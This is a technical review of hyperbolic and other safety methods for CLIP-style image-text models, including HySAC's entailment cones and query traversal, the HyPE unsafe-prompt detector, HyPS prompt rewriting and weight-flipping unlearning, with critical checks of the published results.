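An entailment cone supplies the missing direction. Imagine a lamp at the position of a concept x, pointing directly away from the origin. The cone is the region it lights, and every case of x should lie inside it. The angle between the middle of the beam and its edge, called the half-aperture, is

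ω(x) = arcsin( 2K / (√c‖x̃‖) )

with K = 0.1 in both MERU and HySAC. The beam narrows as x moves outwards, since a general concept has to cover more than a specific one. Close to the origin the formula would ask for the arcsine of a number above one, and the program then sets the half-angle to 90 degrees. How quickly the cones narrow depends on the curvature:

| Length of the concept's ordinary coordinates | Half-angle at curvature 1 | Half-angle at curvature 0.1 |
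|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90° | 90° |
| 0.5 | 24° | 90° |
| 1 | 12° | 39° |
| 2 | 6° | 18° |

To check whether y lies in the cone of x, the training program computes the exterior angle, which is the angle at x between the middle of the beam and the line to y:

ext(x, y) = arccos[ (y₀ + x₀ · c⟨x, y⟩) / (‖x̃‖ · √((c⟨x, y⟩)² − 1)) ]

The entailment loss is the number of degrees (in practice radians) by which y misses the cone:

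max(0, ext(x, y) − ω(x))

Suppose the curvature is 1, a caption is at length 0.5 with a 24-degree cone, and an image is at length 0.6. If their directions from the origin differ by 3 degrees, the exterior angle is about 20 degrees, so the image is inside the cone and the loss is zero. If the directions differ by 5 degrees, the exterior angle is about 32 degrees, and training adjusts the encoders to close the 8-degree gap. Because the two points are so close together, their directions must be almost the same for the image to lie in the caption's cone.

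Even a fully open cone can contain y only if y is farther from the origin than x, because the exterior angle cannot otherwise be below 90 degrees. The loss can therefore still order concepts by distance when the cones no longer narrow.

Cones also nest. If B lies in A's cone, all of B's cone lies inside A's, so A entails everything that B entails. *Modeling Heterogeneous Hierarchies with Relation-specific Hyperbolic Cones* (2021) relies on this property to represent relations such as "is a" and "part of" in databases of facts. In HySAC, training can therefore concentrate on neighbouring steps of a chain, and the longer links follow from these if the cones have their full width.

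### From order embeddings to HyCoCLIP

The idea that a picture is a more specific case of its caption predates its use in hyperbolic space. Vendrov and colleagues built it into their order embeddings in 2016 without using curved space, as Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) point out in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) then introduced cones in the Poincaré ball. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (Le and colleagues, 2019) adapted the cones to the Lorentz model.

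MERU applied entailment cones to CLIP-style models. Desai and colleagues trained it on 12 million image-text pairs, using CLIP's contrastive loss computed with hyperbolic distance and an entailment loss that places each image in the cone of its caption. They reason that a caption omits details of its image. "Exhausted doggo" fits thousands of photographs, "a cat and a dog playing in the street" fits fewer, and one particular photograph of that scene also shows snow, which the caption doesn't mention. MERU learns only from the pairs, without labels marking which captions are general.

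HyCoCLIP, which Pal and colleagues published in 2025, adds a hierarchy within each type of data. As *ARGENT* (Huynh, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes, it applies the same loss to a phrase and the full caption, and to a cropped region and the full image. A crop showing only a dog is the general case, and the whole street scene is one of its specific cases. HySAC, which shares an author with HyCoCLIP, borrowed the idea that the hierarchy need not run from text to image.

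### Safe captions inside, unsafe images outside

HySAC's hierarchy has four levels. From the origin outwards they are the safe caption T, the safe image I, the unsafe caption T* and the unsafe image I*. Writing ≪ for "lies closer to the origin than", Poppi and colleagues want

T ≪ I ≪ T* ≪ I*

for every set of four in ViSU. The first and last steps come from MERU's rule that text is more general than images. The middle step is new, and it puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at a certain distance from the origin.

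Poppi and colleagues justify the middle step by describing unsafe content as a specific case of safe content. This is true of some pairs, such as a brawl in a park and people in a park. But ViSU pairs the gun sentence with the cake, and the loss trains the model to make the photograph of the cake entail the sentence about the gun, even though a gun isn't a specific case of a cake. HySAC trains on ViSU's original pairs, so it inherits the mismatches that SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP try to repair.

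The middle step also reverses MERU's reasoning by treating a detailed photograph as more general than a sentence. So the order is better understood as a convention the designers chose than as a hierarchy they found in the data. It can still be useful for retrieval if the encoder learns to apply it to queries it hasn't seen.

### The training objective

HySAC starts from CLIP's trained encoders and minimises the sum of four contrastive terms and three entailment terms. For a safe image Iᵢ and its caption Tᵢ, the contrastive term is

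−log [ exp(−d(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−d(Iᵢ, Tₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the other captions in the batch. Apart from leaving the matching caption out of the sum, this is CLIP's loss with negative distance in place of cosine similarity. The printed formula lacks the minus signs in front of the distances. This is almost certainly a slip, because the paper defines similarity as negative distance elsewhere, and the printed version would reward the encoders for driving matching pairs apart.

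The program computes the same quantity for four combinations:

- safe images with safe captions
- unsafe images with unsafe captions
- safe images with unsafe captions
- unsafe images with safe captions

The first combination preserves ordinary search, and the second preserves the match between the gun sentence and the gun picture, which Safe-CLIP's training does nothing to maintain. The other two resemble Safe-CLIP's cross-modal redirection, since they pull each unsafe item towards its safe partner. They also treat the rest of the batch as wrong answers, so Yousaf and colleagues' objection about false negatives applies to HySAC too.

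On their own, these terms give the gun sentence two targets, the picture of the gun and the photograph of the cake, and draw all four items of a set together. The entailment terms have to spread them out in the right order. For a general item p and a specific item q, each has the form

max(0, ext(p, q) − η · ω(p))

where η, a multiplier taken from HyCoCLIP, widens or narrows the cone. HySAC uses η = 1, which leaves the width unchanged. One term places the safe image in the cone of the safe caption, another places the unsafe caption in the cone of the safe image, and the last places the unsafe image in the cone of the unsafe caption. Nesting takes care of the rest. If all three terms reach zero, the unsafe image also lies in the cone of the safe caption.

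Unlike Safe-CLIP, HySAC doesn't use a frozen copy of CLIP to keep safe embeddings at their original positions. Its safe embeddings only have to keep matching one another, which helps explain why Poppi and colleagues expected that image generators would need to be adapted.

Training HySAC with low-rank adaptation took 15 hours on eight A100 GPUs. HySAC needs about 20 passes through the data at 37 minutes each, compared with about 10 passes at 24 minutes each for Safe-CLIP, so it takes roughly three times as long to train. Memory use is nearly the same.

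Afterwards Poppi and colleagues measured how far each ViSU training item lay from the origin. In HySAC, the distances formed four separate peaks in the intended order. In MERU, texts and images separated but safe and unsafe items did not. CLIP and Safe-CLIP showed no separation, although the comparison is a little unfair to them. Their embeddings all have the same length, so the researchers had to use the average direction in place of the origin.

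The peaks lie close together, possibly because the contrastive terms pull the four items of a set toward one another. To separate safe images from unsafe ones, Poppi and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.51 and 0.55 and chose the mean, 0.53, for their mixed test set.

### Moving a query towards the origin

Training alone doesn't redirect anything, because an unsafe caption still lands close to unsafe images. Traversal has to move it before the search begins.

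The system embeds the query and looks up a target distance from the origin for the desired kind of result, such as safe images. It moves the query to that distance without changing its direction from the origin. It then searches for the stored items nearest to the new position, leaving those items where they are.

Suppose a safe photograph and an unsafe picture lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 0.50 and 0.56. An unsafe query in that direction at 0.55 is 0.01 from the unsafe picture and 0.05 from the safe photograph, so the unsafe picture ranks first. Traversal moves the query to 0.51, which is 0.01 from the safe photograph and 0.05 from the unsafe picture, so the safe photograph now ranks first. The same move wouldn't change the ranking in CLIP, because shortening a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to other vectors.

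Real items rarely share a direction exactly. At the distances in this example the space is almost flat, and the squared distance between a query at b and an item at r is roughly

(b − r)² + 2br(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their directions. The first part is a penalty for lying at the wrong distance from the origin, which stands for safety. The second part is the familiar mismatch in meaning. Traversal changes the balance between them by choosing b.

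In the example, with the query at 0.51, a safe photograph at 0.50 ranks above the unsafe picture only if its direction is within about 5 degrees of the query's. If the collection has no safe photograph that close in meaning, the unsafe picture still ranks first. Moving the query closer to the origin, to 0.30, raises the limit to about 24 degrees. More safe photographs qualify, but many of them are less related to the query. At the origin, direction would no longer matter, and every query would return the same item, the one closest to the origin.

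An operator can trade relevance for safety by changing one number, without retraining the model. With the setting Poppi and colleagues chose, unsafe-to-safe recall at 1 was 30.5% for unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP as first published.

They also started from an unsafe image, moved the query gradually towards the origin, and retrieved the nearest caption at each step. The captions changed from unsafe to safe while staying on related subjects. These are selected examples, and each caption could appear only once on a path, which makes the change look more gradual than it would in an ordinary search. Kim and colleagues' tests of related models give another reason for caution. When they moved in steps between captions of a region and captions of the full image, the results also changed in an orderly way in plain CLIP, and the pattern was stronger there than in any hyperbolic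 model.

### Where the boundary lies

The target distance for a type of content X is

b = μ + tanh((μ − 0.8)/c) + 1

where μ is the mean distance of items of that type from the origin, c is the curvature, and Poppi and colleagues found the constant 0.8 by trial. They then give the new position of a query q as

q′ = o + b · (q − o)/‖q − o‖

where o is the origin.

Taken literally, the second formula moves the query along a straight line above the bowl, so the result is no longer a point in the space. The paper's supplement describes a procedure that avoids this problem by mapping the query back to the flat sheet with the inverse of the exponential map, shortening the arrow there, and mapping it onto the bowl again.

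The boundary formula depends heavily on the learned curvature. Poppi and colleagues report that curvature starts at 1 and can range from 0.1 to 10 during training, but they don't report its final value. With a mean distance of 0.53, the formula gives a boundary of about 1.27 at curvature 1. That is more than twice the mean distance, so traversal would push the query outwards, past the safe items and towards the unsafe ones. At curvature 0.1, the boundary is about 0.54, which is close to the mean, as it should be. The printed formula therefore makes sense only if training lowered the curvature to near its lower limit.

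Related models did reach a low curvature. Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, trained MERU, HyCoCLIP and two successors, including PHyCLIP, from scratch on three million image-text pairs. In all four, the curvature fell to 0.1 within the first tenth of training. Kim and colleagues found the same value in released versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP.

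Kim and colleagues trace much of this fall to the entailment loss. Lowering the curvature widens every cone, so an image that was outside its caption's cone can end up inside it without the encoder having learned anything about the pair. In the earlier example, the image was 5 degrees off its caption's direction and fell outside a 24-degree cone. At curvature 0.1 that cone would be fully open, and the image would satisfy the loss without moving. The entailment loss is not the only cause, because the curvature still fell, more slowly, when they removed it. The same effect should occur in HySAC's training, perhaps more strongly, since HySAC adds the entailment terms at full weight while MERU and HyCoCLIP multiply theirs by 0.2 and 0.1.

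HySAC's sensitivity to cone width also suggests that its cones were already fully open. Widening them by a quarter cut recall at 1 with unsafe images as queries from 42.1% to 3.6%. Such a large drop would be surprising if the cones had grown from 24 to 30 degrees, but if they were already fully open, widening them further would remove the last requirement that unsafe items lie farther out than safe ones.

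*HyFL-CLIP* (2026), which adapts CLIP to long texts in hyperbolic space, is the one counterexample, as its curvature moved only from 1 to 0.9994. HySAC's curvature could also have stayed near 1, because HySAC too starts from a trained CLIP, whereas Byrman and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A value near 0.1 is more likely, but the published evidence doesn't settle it.

### Every query, or only unsafe ones?

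The paper is also unclear about which queries to move. Its text describes moving a query towards the origin until it reaches the boundary, so a query that starts inside the boundary would stay where it is. But the formula places every query at the boundary, even if that means moving it outwards. Poppi and colleagues describe no step that first checks whether a query is unsafe.

If an operator moves every query, a detector's mistakes can't let an unsafe one through. Safe queries would probably change little, since they already lie near the average distance of safe content. But they would lose any information carried by their own distance, such as how vague or detailed the request was. The operator would also lose the choice that the case for awareness depends on, unless the system kept each query's original position.

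A system can use HySAC's distances to flag unsafe queries and redirect only those, leaving harmless searches unchanged. But this requires the yes-or-no decision that fixed redirection avoids, and an unsafe query on the wrong side of the threshold gets an ordinary search over pictures that include unsafe ones. Wrongly flagging a harmless query does less harm here than in a system that refuses flagged queries, because the user still gets a result.

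### How much the curvature contributes

If the curvature did fall to 0.1, HySAC's embeddings lie in a nearly flat part of the space. A circle of radius 0.53 around the origin is only about 0.5% longer there than in flat space. Even at curvature 1, the difference is about 5%. The exponential growth that makes hyperbolic space suitable for trees appears much farther from the origin.

Byrman and colleagues tested what this means for related models by deleting the exponential map and comparing the flat vectors directly. Average scores in classification and retrieval changed by at most 0.23 percentage points. They then trained flat versions from scratch with the same hierarchy losses, and these had slightly higher average scores in six of eight classification comparisons and seven of eight retrieval comparisons. The researchers trained each version only once and treat the results as a tie. Pascal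 Mettes, who co-authored both HyCoCLIP and HySAC, is also a co-author of this study.

Neither group tested HySAC, and its task differs from theirs because its training items are explicitly labeled as safe or unsafe. Kim and colleagues found no sign in the released models that a specific concept lay farther out than its own parent concept more often than random pairing would produce. HySAC's four peaks are much more clearly ordered by distance, at least between its four types of content.

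This order could be real even if the space is nearly flat, because flat space also has a centre and order embeddings worked without curvature. A nearly flat space would weaken the HySAC paper's stronger claim that the hierarchy is ineffective in ordinary embedding spaces, although a flat version that Poppi and colleagues trained with the same settings failed to learn the hierarchy.

### Later hyperbolic safety models

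Maljkovic and colleagues detect unsafe prompts by their distance from the origin in HySAC's space, then rewrite them instead of using traversal. They also ran Stable Diffusion with HySAC's text encoder and judged its embeddings close enough to CLIP's for this use, although the generator was expected to need adapting.

*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tries to make a model forget concepts rather than make it aware that they are unsafe. It adapts alignment calibration, an unlearning method for CLIP-type models, to the hyperbolic model MERU, so a designer who uses hyperbolic embeddings can still choose to remove unsafe knowledge. Redirection as a whole hasn't moved to hyperbolic space either, since the later methods SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP both use CLIP's ordinary space.

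## Detecting unsafe prompts by distance, then rewriting them

An operator can also use HySAC's distances only to detect unsafe queries, then rewrite the flagged queries instead of moving their embeddings. This relies less on the hierarchy than traversal does, because detection only requires unsafe queries to lie farther out than safe ones. The rewritten query is ordinary text, so it works with any search engine or image generator, and users can see what changed.

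### A distance threshold for images

Poppi and colleagues tested HySAC as a detector of unsafe images. Their classifier, which needs no training of its own, embeds an image and labels it unsafe if the embedding lies beyond a set distance from the origin. They compared it with five existing classifiers, including NudeNet, Q16 and the method behind Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of 17 phrases for unsafe concepts.

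One test set contained 1,000 photographs of nudity from NudeNet's dataset. The other mixed 205 images of nudity, violence and firearms with 237 safe ones. HySAC had the highest accuracy on both, at 99.5% on the NudeNet photographs and 78.9% on the mixed set. The next-best scores were 97.3% and 77.8%, from two different classifiers.

HySAC's two winning figures come from different thresholds. In their supplement, Poppi and colleagues give the results for five thresholds, in percent:

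| Threshold | NudeNet accuracy | Mixed set accuracy | Mixed set false-positive rate | Mixed set false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100 | 50.7 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.52 | 99.5 | 59.7 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.53 | 89.2 | 78.5 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.54 | 59.6 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 23.1 |
| 0.55 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 2.0 | 38.4 |

No threshold in the table makes HySAC the most accurate method on both NudeNet and the mixed set. At a threshold of 0.52, it recognises 99.5% of the NudeNet photographs, but on the mixed set it is less accurate than all five rivals and, by the published rate, wrongly flags 43.7% of the safe images. At 0.53, that rate falls to 16.5%, but accuracy on NudeNet falls to 89.2%, behind two rivals.

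The NudeNet score means little by itself, because that set contains no safe images. A classifier that called every image unsafe would score 100%.

The false-positive rates may also understate the problem. If HySAC had wrongly flagged 16.5% of the 237 safe images and missed 6.8% of the 205 unsafe ones at a threshold of 0.53, its accuracy would be 88%, not the reported 78.5%. The numbers fit better, though not perfectly, if both rates are shares of all 442 images. Safe images make up 53.6% of the set, exactly matching the false-positive rate at 0.51, so HySAC would have flagged every image at that threshold. On this reading, it wrongly flagged about 81% of the safe images at 0.52 and 31% at 0.53.

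These safe images came from PASS, a dataset of photographs without people, so the test doesn't show how HySAC treats harder safe cases, such as a photo of a swimmer or a surgeon.

The results change so quickly because HySAC's four types of content lie close together. A step of 0.01 is about 2% of the distance from the origin, but it can change the labels of a large share of the images. Poppi and colleagues suggest that adjusting the radius of the hyperbolic space could spread the embeddings out and reduce false alarms. Until someone does this, an operator would have to set the threshold using labelled images from their own collection.

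### HyPE: one radius around the safe prompts

Maljkovic and colleagues, none of whom worked on HySAC, apply the same idea to text. Their detector, HyPE (Hyperbolic Prompt Espial), appeared in April 2026. It runs each prompt, either a search query or an instruction to an image generator, through HySAC's frozen text encoder and flags the prompt if its embedding lies too far from the origin.

They treat the task as anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal examples look like and flags everything else. Their starting point is support vector data description, a method from 2004 that looks for a small sphere containing most of the normal examples. The original method learns both the centre and the radius of the sphere. HyPE fixes the centre at the origin and learns only the radius R, by minimising

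½R² + (1/(nν)) Σᵢ max(0, d(pᵢ, o) − R)

where p₁ to pₙ are the embeddings of ViSU's safe captions, o is the origin and d is hyperbolic distance. The first part keeps the radius small. The second adds a penalty for every safe caption outside it, in proportion to how far outside it lies. The number ν sets the balance between them, and a larger ν weakens the penalty and so shrinks the radius. (One passage in the paper describes the effect of ν the wrong way round, but the formula and the experiments agree.)

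The decision rule is then

harmful if d(p, o) > R, otherwise safe

The formula determines how many safe captions end up outside the radius. Widening the radius R increases its first part at a rate of R and reduces its second at a rate of f/ν, where f is the fraction of safe captions still outside. The two rates are equal at the best radius, so f = νR. Maljkovic and colleagues use ν = 0.0325. If the radius is about 0.5, as HySAC's image thresholds suggest, f is about 1.6%, so training HyPE amounts to choosing a cut-off that lets about 98% of ViSU's safe captions through.

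HyPE's designers say they trained it only on harmless prompts, but this is true only in the narrow sense that they fitted its radius to such prompts. HySAC's encoder had already learned from ViSU's unsafe captions to place such sentences far from the origin. The researchers also chose ν, which determines the radius, by trying a range of values on ViSU's validation set and keeping the one with the best overall score. That set includes unsafe captions, so they in effect used labelled unsafe prompts to set the radius. HyPE is closer to an ordinary trained classifier than its description suggests, and good results on ViSU's categories don't show that it would detect a kind of harm its encoder had never seen.

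To show that HySAC's encoder suits this job, Maljkovic and colleagues took about 23,000 safe and unsafe prompts and examined the five nearest neighbours of each. In HySAC's space, 91% of the neighbours had the same label as the prompt, compared with 78% in CLIP's and 60% in Safe-CLIP's. Chance would give about 50%. This supports the claim by HySAC's designers that fixed redirection makes unsafe text harder to recognise.

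They also fitted the same type of detector to plain CLIP embeddings, and it did little better than flagging every prompt. That comparison can't show whether the hyperbolic space helped, because HySAC was trained on ViSU's safe and unsafe pairs and CLIP was not.

### HyPE and five other detectors

A detector can fail by missing harmful prompts or by flagging harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

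F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Maljkovic and colleagues compared HyPE with five existing detectors on six sets of prompts. Three sets pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one about a similar scene:

- ViSU's test set, with 5,000 pairs
- MMA, with 905 pairs, in which the language model GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless versions
- SneakyPrompt, with 182 pairs made in the same way

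The other three datasets each contain only one type of prompt, so the researchers report accuracy. They are 30,000 harmless COCO captions, 340 sexual or violent prompts selected from I2P, and NSFW56k, which has 56,000 machine-written descriptions of unsafe images.

| Detector | ViSU (F1) | MMA (F1) | SneakyPrompt (F1) | COCO (accuracy) | I2P (accuracy) | NSFW56k (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
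| NSFW-Classifier | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DiffGuard | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Detoxify | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Latent Guard | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GuardT2I | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| HyPE | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

HyPE has or ties for the best score on every set. Its weakest result is on I2P, where it misses a third of the prompts, probably because many of them have harmless wording. NSFW-Classifier catches almost as many I2P prompts, but it also flags 39% of the COCO captions.

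Some of the competing detectors' scores look wrong. ViSU's safe captions come from COCO, so a detector should flag a similar share of safe captions in both datasets. DiffGuard's precision of 0.27 and recall of 0.36 on ViSU imply that it flagged 97% of the safe captions, yet it flagged only 1% on COCO. GuardT2I has a similar gap, with 83% on ViSU and 23% on COCO. If DiffGuard's false-alarm rate on ViSU were about 1%, its F1 there would be about 0.53 instead of 0.31, still far below HyPE's.

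It matters more how HyPE treats harmless prompts that don't resemble its training data. The 0.99 on COCO doesn't show this, because HyPE's radius was fitted to COCO captions. On ViSU, where precision and recall are both 0.98, HyPE wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts, much as the formula predicts. On SneakyPrompt, its precision was only 0.68 with a recall of 0.93, so it wrongly flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. There are only 182 of these, and they are difficult cases, such as "A woman in red lingerie is dancing with a man", but a real service would receive many prompts like them.

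A test in other languages supports the same conclusion. Maljkovic and colleagues machine-translated ViSU's test set into Spanish, French and Italian. HyPE scored an F1 of 0.81 in each, while no other method they tested scored above 0.58. But its false-alarm rate, again calculated from precision and recall, rose from about 2% in English to 33% in Spanish, 29% in French and 24% in Italian. The captions describe the same scenes, so translation alone must have pushed many of them outside the radius. HyPE's safe region seems to fit English photo captions best. None of the six test sets consists of the short, fragmentary queries people type into search engines, so the false-alarm rate on those is unknown.

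A detector could also score well on ViSU by recognising machine-written text, because people wrote the safe captions and a language model wrote the unsafe ones. The result on MMA is some evidence that HyPE doesn't rely on this. A language model wrote the harmless half of MMA's prompts, so a detector of machine-written text would tend to flag the wrong ones, but HyPE still reached 0.95.

HyPE is also easy to run, since each check takes one pass through a text encoder and one comparison. Operators should check its labels first, because the paper uses 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, while the released software, *HyPE + HyPS*, returns 1 for harmless prompts and 0 for harmful ones. A filter that applied the paper's labels to the software's output would block harmless prompts and let harmful ones through.

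### HyPS: finding and changing the words

Instead of refusing a flagged prompt, Maljkovic and colleagues pass it to a second program, HyPS (Hyperbolic Prompt Sanitization), which rewrites it.

To find the words that caused the flag, HyPS uses integrated gradients, a general method for explaining the output of a neural network. The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a starting vector. The method compares these vectors with a neutral baseline. It moves from the baseline to the real prompt in small steps, and at each step it measures how much a slight change in each token would change the detector's output. For token i, the total over all the steps is

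aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

where xᵢ is the token's vector, xᵢ′ is the baseline vector, F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. HyPS then adds up the scores of the tokens that belong to one word.

The token scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the prompt and the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is the distance from the origin, and that the gun sentence lies at 0.56 and the baseline at 0.48. The method then has 0.08 to divide among the words. It might assign 0.04 to "gun", 0.03 to "deadly" and 0.01 to everything else, and HyPS would then change "gun" and "deadly".

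These scores explain the detector's decision, but they don't always locate the harm. Maljkovic and colleagues collected the words that HyPS picked most often, and most were plainly sexual or violent. When they let it pick two words per prompt, "woman" and "legs" also appeared, because these words often appear alongside harmful ones. Some prompts have no harmful word, such as their example "a bird eating a head", where only the combination of words is disturbing.

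HyPS can change the words in three ways:

- **Removal** deletes them.
- **Thesaurus and removal** replaces each word with its opposite from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, and deletes it if there is none. If there are several opposites, it takes the one that CLIP rates most similar to the original word.
- **Thesaurus and language model** also starts with the thesaurus, but if a word has no opposite, the language model Qwen3-14B supplies a safe replacement.

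If the word appears on a public list of more than 1,400 offensive words, the language model is instructed to replace it. Otherwise, the model is instructed to read the whole sentence and may leave the word alone. This makes the model less likely to change innocent words such as "woman" needlessly, and it lets the model turn the bird's meal into fruit or bread.

The thesaurus can supply words that don't fit the meaning of the prompt. "Naked" becomes "clothed", as intended, but in another published example, a man who has a gun and shoots at tennis players becomes a man who "has a green and nose-dive at other players". "Nose-dive" is presumably there as the opposite of "shoot" in the sense of prices shooting up. The image generator still produced a harmless tennis scene from this sentence, so a rewrite can work even if it makes no sense to a reader.

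### Judging the rewrites

Maljkovic and colleagues ran HyPS on the ViSU prompts that HyPE had flagged, then ran HyPE again on the results. HyPE classified 85% of the prompts as safe after removal and 65% after HyPS used the thesaurus and language model.

This test is circular because HyPS picks the words that contributed most to HyPE's decision. Taking them out should lower HyPE's score almost by design, whether or not the sentence has become harmless. The test can only reveal unsafe rewrites that HyPE still flags, and HyPE's result on I2P suggests that it misses some harmful prompts.

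HyPE may also keep flagging a sentence that is now harmless, particularly if the rewriting has made it odd. The 20-point gap between the two methods could therefore mean that the language model left more harm in place, or that HyPE wrongly rejected more of its harmless sentences, so the gap doesn't show that removal is safer.

A separate classifier or human reviewers could check how often rewritten prompts still produce unsafe pictures. The ShieldCLIP paper used both to check its generated images. For HyPS, Maljkovic and colleagues show examples of harmless generated pictures but don't report how often the pictures were unsafe after rewriting. They measured how closely the pictures matched the original harmful prompts, and found that rewriting reduced the match. An irrelevant picture would also match the prompt poorly, so this measure can't distinguish it from a good replacement.

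Their measure of preserved meaning, cosine similarity to the original prompt, has the opposite weakness, because a rewrite that changed nothing would score 1. A high score is therefore good only if the rewrite also removed the harm. Rewrites by the thesaurus and language model averaged 0.82 with one text encoder and 0.87 with CLIP's.

The retrieval test is more informative because it doesn't use HyPE for scoring. The researchers used plain CLIP to search UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images with captions, first with 3,702 unsafe captions and then with the rewritten versions. The results are percentages.

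| Query | First result safe | Top five results safe | Original caption's image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Removal | 49.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Thesaurus and removal | 49.0 | 44.1 | 7.0 |
| Thesaurus and language model | 49.3 | 44.2 | 7.1 |

(The last column assumes that recall in this test counts the image belonging to the original caption, which the paper doesn't spell out.)

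Rewriting changes the results, but half of the searches still return an unsafe image first. This is expected because HyPS keeps as much of the scene as it can, and the unsafe pictures in the collection show the same kinds of scenes. A query about a man sitting in the bushes may still match an unsafe picture of a man in the bushes. Without traversal, only the words of the new query favour the safe picture. An operator could classify the stored pictures in advance and leave out the unsafe ones, but HySAC's own image classifier would be risky for this because of its false alarms.

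The improvement is hard to judge. A score of exactly zero for the unsafe captions is suspicious, because CLIP ranked the original image first for only 39.5% of them, and one would expect at least a few of the other top results to be safe images. The researchers may have searched only unsafe images for these captions, or scored them differently. Maljkovic and colleagues also don't report what share of the images in the pool were safe. If about half were, a random pick would do as well as the rewritten queries.

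The three ways of rewriting differ by less than half a point in this test, so for picture search, a 14-billion-parameter language model made the results almost no safer than HyPS did by deleting words. When HyPE classified the rewritten prompts, removal scored 20 points higher than the thesaurus and the language model. The two tests used prompts from different datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a rewrite's success with HyPE is a poor guide to the safety of the search results.

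## The case for removing unsafe concepts and the case for refusing

Redirection and rewriting both require someone to decide what an unsafe query should become, and many of the faults described so far come from that decision. Removal and refusal avoid it, because a developer only has to choose which concepts to remove, and an operator who refuses a query returns nothing.

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, object to filters, as Safe-CLIP's designers do, because people can bypass them. But they also distrust Safe-CLIP's kind of retraining, since a network may forget useful things when it learns something new. Ideally, developers would remove only the unsafe concepts. They can try to do this in the training data, the weights or the embeddings.

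### Filtering the training data

A model that never saw unsafe material has nothing for an attacker to recover, whereas attackers have restored concepts that developers had removed from finished image generators. Yousaf and colleagues accept that filtering the training data can work but call it computationally infeasible for datasets such as LAION-5B, which contains billions of image-text pairs. Poppi and colleagues considered cleaning at that scale ineffective in practice. A developer who later changes the definition of "unsafe" also has to filter again and train a new model from scratch.

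The main evidence on filtered data in this field comes from the CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B. In the Safe-CLIP tests on real photographs, Poppi and colleagues gave three models unsafe captions and measured the percentage for which the first result was an unsafe picture.

| Source of the unsafe photographs | CLIP | DataComp-1B | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1 | 55.6 | 8.4 |
| Web addresses listed as pornographic | 55.2 | 49.7 | 9.8 |
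| SMID (harm, discrimination and similar) | 47.8 | 64.0 | 16.7 |

The model trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, did barely better than CLIP on nudity and clearly worse on SMID. This doesn't prove that filtering is useless, because the two models' training data differs in more than the filtering. The DataComp-1B model also ranked the right photograph first for 46.7% of safe captions, against 36.8% for CLIP, and a model that matches captions more accurately may match unsafe ones more accurately too. A clean test would compare models trained on the same dataset before and after filtering.

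Still, the result shows that a filtered dataset doesn't guarantee a safe model. A filter that catches 99% of ten million unsafe pairs leaves 100,000 for the model to learn from. Even a perfect filter would leave harmless photographs of people, bedrooms and kitchen knives, and a model that learns these concepts can use them to place an unsafe caption near an unsafe picture.

### Flipping weights

D'Incà and colleagues wanted to make a trained model safer without training it further. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), looks for the weights that matter more for processing unsafe inputs than safe ones, and reverses their signs.

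They first drew 400 sets of four from ViSU's training data for each of the twenty categories. They ran the safe and unsafe items through each encoder and recorded how strongly the units in each layer responded. A weight θᵢⱼ connects unit i in one layer to unit j in the next, and its score for a given input is

φᵢⱼ = [ (1/n) Σₖ ‖zₖ‖ · |θₖⱼ| ] × [ (1/m) Σₖ ‖zᵢ‖ · |θᵢₖ| ]

where zₖ is the response of unit k, and n and m are the numbers of units in the two layers. The first bracket measures how much signal unit j receives and the second how much unit i sends out. The program divides the score by the standard deviation of unit i's response, so that steady signals count for more, and averages it over the safe inputs and over the unsafe inputs separately. The weight's final score is the unsafe average divided by the safe one. In the text encoder, the program also multiplies this by the size of the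 weight.

With invented numbers, a weight that averages 0.9 on both unsafe and safe inputs gets a ratio of 1, because it isn't specific to unsafe inputs. A weight that averages 0.6 on unsafe inputs and 0.2 on safe ones gets a ratio of 3, which makes it a candidate for editing. In each layer it edits, the program selects the highest-scoring weights until together they account for 2% of the layer's total. (The printed rule compares each weight's share of the total with 98%, which hardly any weight could reach, so the description in words is presumably correct.) It then multiplies the selected weights by −1, which reverses their contribution instead of removing it, as setting them to zero would.

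The method needs no training, but it requires labelled unsafe data and a good deal of trial and error. D'Incà and colleagues edit one type of layer in each encoder, and they used validation data to choose which type. When they edited the text encoder's fully connected layers instead, ordinary retrieval performance fell almost to zero.

### SafeGround and the effect on safe queries

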